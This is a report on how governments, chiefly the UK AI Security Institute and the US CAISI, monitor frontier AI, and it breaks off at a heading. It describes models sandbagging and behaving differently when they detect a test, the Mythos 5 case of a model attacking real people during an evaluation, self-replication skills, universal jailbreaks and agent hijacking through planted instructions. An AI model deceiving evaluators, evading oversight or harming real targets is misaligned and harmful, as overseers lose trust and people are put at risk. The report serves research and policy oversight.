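# How governments and international bodies monitor frontier AI

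## What government monitoring of AI is and where it began

Government monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) is the repeated, systematic collection of information for public decision-makers about what AI systems can do, where people use them and what risks they pose. Today it focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several governments run institutes that test these models, sometimes before their public release. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to file reports. Groups of scientists backed jointly by many governments also write shared assessments of the evidence.

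Monitoring and regulation often overlap, but they differ in their powers. A regulator sets rules and can punish a company that breaks them, while a monitoring body may have no such power. When the United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 (since February 2025 the AI Security Institute, or AISI), the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Its mission was to "minimise surprise". A law that obliges developers to report combines the two, because it is a rule whose purpose is to provide information. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, separates three capacities that governments need: situational awareness, policymaking that can adapt quickly, and readiness for incidents. Monitoring provides situational awareness, but a government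 can have that and still not act.

### The proposal of 2021

An early and detailed case for monitoring was *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, then a new AI developer and now one of the companies that governments watch. Whittlestone and Clark complained that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard even though researchers had worked on the underlying technologies for well over a decade. Officials who wanted to know about AI usually convened experts, which was slow and haphazard.

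Whittlestone and Clark's remedy rests on a distinction between measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which is measuring continuously to detect changes. They used facial recognition as an example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that performance varied with gender and skin type. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated more than a hundred systems and found large demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. They conceded that a one-off gathering of experts is sometimes the best tool, especially where people know very little. But a government will often not know that it needs to convene experts until continuous monitoring has detected the development they should examine.

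They wanted governments to assess systems already on the market for bias, robustness, and capabilities that a malicious user could exploit. They also wanted governments to monitor research and development. Governments could count and map publications to see which subfields were growing, follow scores on benchmarks (standard tests that researchers share), and track the inputs to AI progress, namely computing power, data, talent and money. They valued inputs because these can change before performance does. For example, a government that knew who was using very large amounts of computing power would have a fair idea of who was about to build a very capable language model. Officials who noticed a spike in publications on AI for cyberattacks could respond with more money for cyberdefence.

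Much of this data already existed, but Whittlestone and Clark thought that nobody except governments would assemble it reliably. Universities and think tanks published indexes comparing countries (Clark himself had co-written one, Stanford's AI Index), but they lacked a government's access to national data, and some might not last. Companies measured what suited them and stopped when it no longer did. Amazon ran an annual contest from 2015 to 2017 to see how well robots could pick and stow items, then dropped it. Whittlestone and Clark understood that it did so because progress had disappointed the company. If companies wrote the tests for their own products, they would also be judging their own work. A public team would leave the state with skilled staff and reusable tools.

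They advised starting with a small project that meets a clear policy need for a named part of government. They suggested, among other projects, a national record of concrete harms from AI, a competition to find weaknesses in widely used computer-vision systems, and an analysis of publications to show where a country's research was strong or weak. An existing agency with some extra funding could do any of these. They worried that a "measurement body" might never quite connect with decision-makers and might produce the wrong kind of information for them.

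Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials normally see what an ordinary customer sees, with some confidential sharing of information about security threats. They did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This was a modest and politically sensible request in 2021. Monitoring on these terms would now miss a good deal, because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

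Governments moved from proposals to institutions at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) states that 28 countries, including China and the United States, backed the summit's declaration, but only 11 backed the agreement with leading developers to collaborate on safety evaluations. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), that agreement covered state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The UK also launched its institute at the summit, and participants backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Several participants already thought that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

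### Basic concepts

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK, places the frontier at models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The frontier therefore moves as new models are released, and a model can fall behind it without changing. A government that monitors a fixed list of models will soon be monitoring some that are no longer at the frontier and missing newer ones that are.

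**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like it as a rough proxy for capability because it is a single number that developers can estimate in advance. The proxy is becoming less accurate. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. This does not add to training compute, so thresholds based only on training miss the improvement.

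A **capability evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, such as a set of hacking exercises or biology problems. Success in a well-built test shows that the model has the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. In experiments, some models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

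**Pre-deployment access** means that a government tester can examine a model before its public release. Developers sometimes also supply a version with weaker safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes this practice in the United States. Weaker safeguards help testers assess what a model can do, because its refusal of a dangerous request reveals little about whether it could have fulfilled it.

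The **time horizon** measures an AI model's capability on a scale that non-specialists can understand. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a range of tasks, then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, it was around 110 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

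This number is easy to misread. It does not measure how long a model can work alone. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that a model can do anything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than real work. A model's chance of success at its horizon also varies by task, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

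### Four channels of information

Whittlestone and Clark mainly had *public sources* in mind: papers, benchmark scores, products on sale and press reports. A released model produces a lot of evidence whether or not its developer cooperates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and the scrutiny of competitors. A model that a company uses only internally produces none of this. Public sources also contain little information about training data or safety problems that arose during development, and outsiders can hardly check the work by repeating it, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Coverage is incomplete even for released models. In early September 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

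*Voluntary access* gives governments more detailed information. A company can hand over an unreleased model or, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, informally brief officials on a new capability or early findings from its own tests. This lets a government check claims it would otherwise have to take on trust. In 2023 the UK government observed that no outside party could verify companies' own evaluations. But the company chooses what to show and when. The Next Web reported that companies could withdraw from the 2026 American testing agreements at any time and that no statute required an evaluation before release. A government therefore has no guarantee of keeping its access, and it may be slow to criticise the firms that provide it.

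*Legal duties to report* remove that dependence, at least in principle. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments may need to restrain AI development, treats whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as a minimum. The laws that existed in January 2026 required less. Kwon and Casper read California's and New York's laws as requiring summaries of risk from internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data or any independent check. The EU required detailed reports once a developer placed a model on the market, and mainly a high-level safety framework before then. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, because a regulator needs to know that a system exists before it can ask the right questions, and only the company knows about its internal systems.

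Developers have reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets and security. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a compromise of high-level public disclosures, redacted reports and secure audits of the kind other industries use. This would address most of these concerns, but it would not help with a developer who files a misleading report unless the auditors could inspect the systems themselves.

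*Intelligence collection* can cover developers who have no duty to report to a government. Domestic reporting laws do not reach laboratories in rival states, but *The Closing Window* calls for governments to track progress abroad too. Intelligence services may learn of unannounced projects, but how much they know about AI laboratories is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how well this form of monitoring works. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that officials may be unable to share some intelligence without exposing its sources or methods. Even a correct and early finding can therefore be useless to a legislator who lacks clearance, or to the company that could fix the problem.

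### From event to decision

Late information is a weak basis for a decision, and it can be late for different reasons. The path from an event to a decision can be divided into five steps. First, an event happens, such as a developer finishing a model that can break into computer networks. Second, someone produces evidence of it through a test or an investigation. Third, someone writes a report. Fourth, a reader with the power to act receives the report. Fifth, that reader or their government makes a decision.

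Each interval has its own causes of delay. Testing delays the evidence of an event. METR needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time for a time-horizon evaluation, partly because staff must check whether the model cheated. Drafting and review then delay the report, which often also has an evidence cut-off, the date after which the writers take in no new findings. The finished report may be slow to reach the people who decide if the monitoring body has no channel to them, as Whittlestone and Clark feared. To address this problem, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass the noteworthy reports to the agencies and companies that could act on them.

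Two of these delays are worth measuring in every case. The publication lag is the time between a development and the publication of the official report that covers it. The decision lag is the time between when a government receives information and when it acts on it. The two do not simply add up to the total delay. A minister may hear the result of a confidential test months before it is published, in which case the publication lag overstates how long the government went without the information. A report may also be published promptly but go unread, which neither lag would show. If a company uses a model internally for several months before releasing it, counting a lag from the release date makes the monitors look faster than they were.

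If time horizons double every T months, a decision comes L months after the event that prompts it, and nothing else changes, the newest models at the time of the decision have a horizon 2^(L/T) times as long as that of the models in the evidence. With the seven-month doubling time from METR's first paper, the horizon doubles during a seven-month delay and quadruples during a fourteen-month one. If the doubling time were half as long, the horizon would grow sixteenfold in the same fourteen months. This factor measures how out of date the evidence is, not how much danger a government has missed, because the risk need not grow in step with the horizon.

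Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts on weak evidence may adopt a useless or harmful policy, while one that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The quickest way to shorten the publication lag is to check less, which makes the evidence weaker.

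## The UK AI Security Institute and its Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests frontier models, researches ways to make them safer and briefs ministers on its findings. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and instead wants to help the industry develop technical standards.

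AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. The move put AISI closer to the centre of power, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* This is a serious risk for AISI because its value lies mostly in technical staff whom AI companies would also like to hire. AISI has also changed directors. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* as director after only a few months there, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell held the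 post jointly.

The July announcement gave neither a budget nor a headcount for AISI. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists more than 60 contributors, which gives a rough idea of the institute's size, though other staff may not have worked on the report. AISI also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a grant programme for keeping AI systems under control. According to the AI Security Institute, the project had £27 million by February 2026, including money from partners.

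### Access by agreement

AISI can test unreleased models because companies agree to give it access. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, for example, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. For a test, the company lets AISI's software query a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an API, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. The model normally stays on the company's computers, and AISI often cannot fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), although someone who had stolen the model could.

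AISI then gives its findings to the company, which decides what to do about them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that these findings strengthen safeguards and help companies weigh the risks of deployment. The findings also go to national security agencies and foreign partners. In return for giving AISI access, companies get skilled attackers who look for weaknesses before criminals find them.

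This exchange lasts only while the companies want it to, and perhaps only while the US government allows it. AISI lost some of its access in September 2026. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This wording suggests that a company's consent was no longer enough for AISI to get access to its models.

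### The Trends Report of December 2025

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had published some individual studies but no overview until 18 December 2025, when it released the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and concentrates on language models that developers released between 2022 and October 2025.

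The report does not name the models or companies behind AISI's own results. Most of its charts have a line tracking the best result any model had achieved by each date. This line does not show how far behind other developers were, or whether the same company led throughout.

AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years in cybersecurity according to the report's glossary, though its summary of milestones gives less than one year. Expert-level tasks require at least ten years. In late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time, but by the time of the report the best models averaged 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, though this is far short of doing expert work reliably.

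AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into through a long chain of steps. One range had nine stages, and AISI published results for the first three, each tested in isolation. Over time, models completed the easiest of the three more often, but they seldom completed the other two. So at the end of 2025, models were good at individual hacking tasks but still poor at realistic attacks.

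AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook them in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year. By 2025 the best model scored about 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score.

AISI also looked at laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, because knowing the answers doesn't mean someone can do the work. It asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These are odds rather than probabilities, so if one in five people in the internet group had succeeded,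 slightly over half of the model group would have. AISI checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. It also reports that novices with a model's help succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. This result would matter most for judging the risk of biological weapons, but AISI gives no numbers for it.

**Self-replication.** AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would need all the steps to work in sequence without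 anyone noticing. At the time, AISI thought such an attempt was unlikely to succeed.

**Safeguards.** AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But some systems had become much harder to break. The time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The developer's effort mattered more than the model's capability, which explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness in data from a public attack competition. AISI found much less progress in safeguards against other kinds of misuse and in open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter.

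**Human influence.** Larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation, and training a model to persuade helped even more than size. The same techniques tended to make models' claims less accurate, but AISI found no sign that ordinary use left people misinformed. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did. AISI notes that other studies have found otherwise. In a separate survey of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

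Governments and companies already had most of these results. Publication gave everyone else two years of measurements from a tester with no product to sell, many of them on private test sets that no outsider could have run. The government hoped the report would "cut through hype and misinformation" and said it would inform policy. Some results reached the public late. Models had overtaken the biology experts almost two years before the report appeared, and officials could have known long before the public did.

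The Frontier AI Trends Report describes how an expert broke one company's biological safeguards in ten minutes but does not name the company, so customers and legislators cannot press it to improve. AISI says it left out names because it wanted to show trends, not rank developers. Anonymity probably also makes companies more willing to cooperate. AISI's 2026 posts do name the models they discuss.

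### How AISI estimates a trend

The report's most quoted finding is that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI estimated this by applying METR's time-horizon method to its own cyber tasks.

Where METR timed people at work, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long each task would take. AISI then runs each model on each task, normally ten times, and records the share of successes. A model that succeeds three times out of ten scores 0.3 on that task. Longer tasks generally have lower scores, and a standard way to describe the decline is the curve

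p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Every model thus yields one number, h, which can be plotted against the model's release date.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. If the horizon doubles every T months, then

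log₂ h = c + d/T

where d is the release date in months and c is a constant. The line's slope is 1/T, and T is the doubling time.

AISI states that the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. A rise from exactly ten minutes to sixty in those 30 months would be about 2.6 doublings, or one every 12 months. AISI's figure of eight months would require a starting horizon nearer five minutes. Starting a few minutes higher therefore lengthens the estimated doubling time by half, and those early values are among the hardest to measure because experts are guessing the length of very short tasks. AISI calls its eight months an "estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time could be shorter.

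AISI also plots each model at its first release date, even where it tested a later and possibly better version, as it did for some models from before 2025. This can make the early models look stronger than they were at release and the trend look flatter than it was.

AISI also publishes error bars for many of its average scores. It calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of a model's success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.08, or eight percentage points. This treats each task as an independent observation, so the standard error will be too small if many tasks rely on the same trick. The error bars also do not show whether the tasks resemble real hacking.

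### The figures since December 2025

Within two months, AISI revised its estimate of the cyber doubling time from an upper bound of eight months to 4.7 months, in February 2026. The revision does not necessarily mean that progress accelerated that sharply over the winter. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* attributes the change to the inclusion of newer models, and 4.7 months is consistent with the earlier upper bound. The difference is still large for planning purposes, since the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

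A May 2026 post added that two recent models had exceeded both trends. The AI Security Institute said the doubling rate had become faster over time, but called its own cyber suite "narrow". Two models above the trends are too few to show whether this is a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

According to its website, AISI estimated in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of the leading companies' closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The Trends Report had given a gap of four to eight months, but that figure came from other organisations' general benchmarks, so it can't be compared with the July estimate to show a trend. The July figure is more useful to security officials because they can use it to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a capability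 that AISI has just seen in a closed model.

AISI had promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but by 2 December 2026 it had not published a second, and its website still directed visitors to the first. That edition gives the eight-month doubling time, with no note that AISI has replaced it. The newer results are in separate posts and papers, which come out faster, but a busy official would have to piece them together.

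One post, on 1 December 2026, described Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. This cyber range had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some news reports give a figure of about five hours, which seems to describe a single, faster run. A year earlier, models had seldom got past the second stage of a nine-stage range, even when they could attempt that stage separately.

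AISI said of the range, "It was solved the first time we used it" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). This is a problem for a monitoring body because a test that every new model passes can't measure the next advance. AISI now takes longer to build a hard test than developers take to produce a model that passes it.

AISI published its results quickly, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, though the delay was longer counting from when OpenAI first had the capability. OpenAI had given AISI an earlier version of the model to test. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Burnham received the findings before he spoke publicly about AI on 30 November, a day ahead of the public. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's design, issued advice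 to organisations alongside the results.

AISI can also write directly to the prime minister. On 29 November, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* about AI systems that help to build their successors, and Burnham cited the letter the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked AISI to publish it. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI thought that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but remained "highly uncertain".

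### How much weight the tests can bear

All these figures come from tests that are narrower than the real work they represent. AISI's cyber suite consists of well-defined tasks, and even Zero Energy was a small network with no real users or human defenders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

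AISI accepts that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, but says its tests can also understate what a model can do, because it doesn't give models unlimited computing power or always build the best tools around them. In one of its own experiments, AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With its best scaffold, AISI could also reach a 25% success rate using 13% as much text processing as before.

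These errors run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Scores in cyber, biology and software have risen too much and too consistently for measurement error to explain the rise, though its exact rate is less certain. If AISI's scaffolds have improved over the years, some of the models' apparent progress is due to better scaffolding.

Test awareness is a harder problem, because a model that recognises a test could hide a capability altogether. AISI confirmed that models can subtly underperform when told to. To find out whether they do so unprompted, it used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for reasoning about deliberate failure. It found none, though in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

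That was moderately reassuring in 2025, but the method catches only models that write down their intentions. AISI also tried probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both they and the monitor became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task, partly because deliberate failure is hard to tell from an honest mistake. Probes also need access to a model's internals, which an ordinary API does not provide.

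In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during an evaluation in August 2026. According to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to say clearly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, and justified the attacks by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. Government testers therefore cannot assume that a model will behave well once it has evidence that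 the people affected are real.

The last weakness is that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. Its record only partly supports the suspicion that this makes it too gentle, since it reported that it could break every system's safeguards and published the Mythos 5 findings under the model's name. But it cannot study anything that a company keeps to itself. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the November letter, AISI told Burnham that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments risk learning of new capabilities late. Much of the letter's evidence on automated AI research came from the developers' own estimates.

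Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, argued in ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. AISI is instead working with developers on voluntary standards for monitoring, transparency and risk management, which it planned to publish in draft within weeks of the letter. This approach preserves its relationships with developers, and companies may be better able to follow standards they helped write, but AISI has no recourse against a developer that declines. In October the government said it would explore how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the regime of its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under a reporting duty, officials would learn when something had gone wrong, but AISI would still have to ask developers for access to their models.

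## The US testing centre at the Commerce Department and the executive order of June 2026

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Within a month the centre had become the Center for Advancing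 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's work changed little when it was renamed. It measures what frontier models can do in fields that matter to national security, mainly hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Like AISI, it cannot stop a release. Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to lead assessments related to national security. It also tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. No statute gives it any of these duties, so a president can rearrange or ignore the centre without asking Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it.

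### Testing by agreement

Trump revoked a 2023 requirement that developers report to the government, so the centre depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part, though its list of five did not include Meta.

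The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. CAISI said that companies often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none, and that it could also run tests in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The taskforce is useful because NIST's scientists know how to measure things, but much of the government's knowledge of weapons and hacking is in other departments.

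By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It did not break this total down, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many tests took place before release or how thorough they were. In March, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the centre joined the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems without exposing confidential data. It also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

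### The evaluation of DeepSeek

Only a small part of this work became public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known publication, released on 30 September 2025, concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI had been asked in the AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, including how closely their outputs matched the Chinese Communist Party's line. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI could download them without the company's consent.

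CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. On the 13 benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, one American model performed similarly to V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap, but a model with a low price per word of output can still cost more per task if it needs more words or more attempts.

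The differences in security were much larger. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents handled during a task, to see whether the agents would follow them instead of the user's request. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as agents built on the American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nonetheless risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

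These results are useful to an organisation choosing a model, but the 8% measures resistance to a technique that was already well known. The American models may still have been vulnerable to a determined attacker, since AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Three of the four American models were closed, so their developers could add filters on their own servers, which nobody can force onto a downloaded model. Part of the security gap may therefore come from how companies distribute their models, though the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss.

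The evaluation also served the administration's trade policy. When CAISI published it, Lutnick warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This political use does not make the measurements wrong, and CAISI named every model it tested, which AISI's Trends Report did not do. But when an agency mainly publishes criticism of foreign products, readers can't tell whether domestic products would have done well or whether the agency has kept quiet about them. The evaluation came out about six weeks after the release of V3.1 and more than eight months after that of R1.

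### What the June order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the leading roles to security and financial officials. Its third section required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build two things within 60 days.

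One measure in the order was a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies would use it to set a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". The order says that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, to designating a particular model, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, so one official would set the threshold and decide which models exceed it.

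The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, even though CAISI also tests models in biology.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model still in development counted as covered. If it did, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government would choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry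 wanted 14.

BGR found one other notable change from the draft. The final text adds the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to the list of people the agencies must consult. It does not mention CAISI.

Nothing in the order's third section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so agencies cannot use the order as the legal basis for one. The order does not rule out compulsory approval of new models altogether, though officials and companies often describe it that way. Congress could still create such a requirement, and the government can still use its powers under other laws, as it did when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

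The order gave the NSA a formal role in evaluating frontier AI before deployment, and it was the first time a president had put the process into an order. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called it the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier AI, which is hard to reconcile with the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier and its tests of unreleased models. Some administration officials complained at the time that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

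The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Unlike the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, it does not collect evidence about the AI models themselves.

### The unpublished framework

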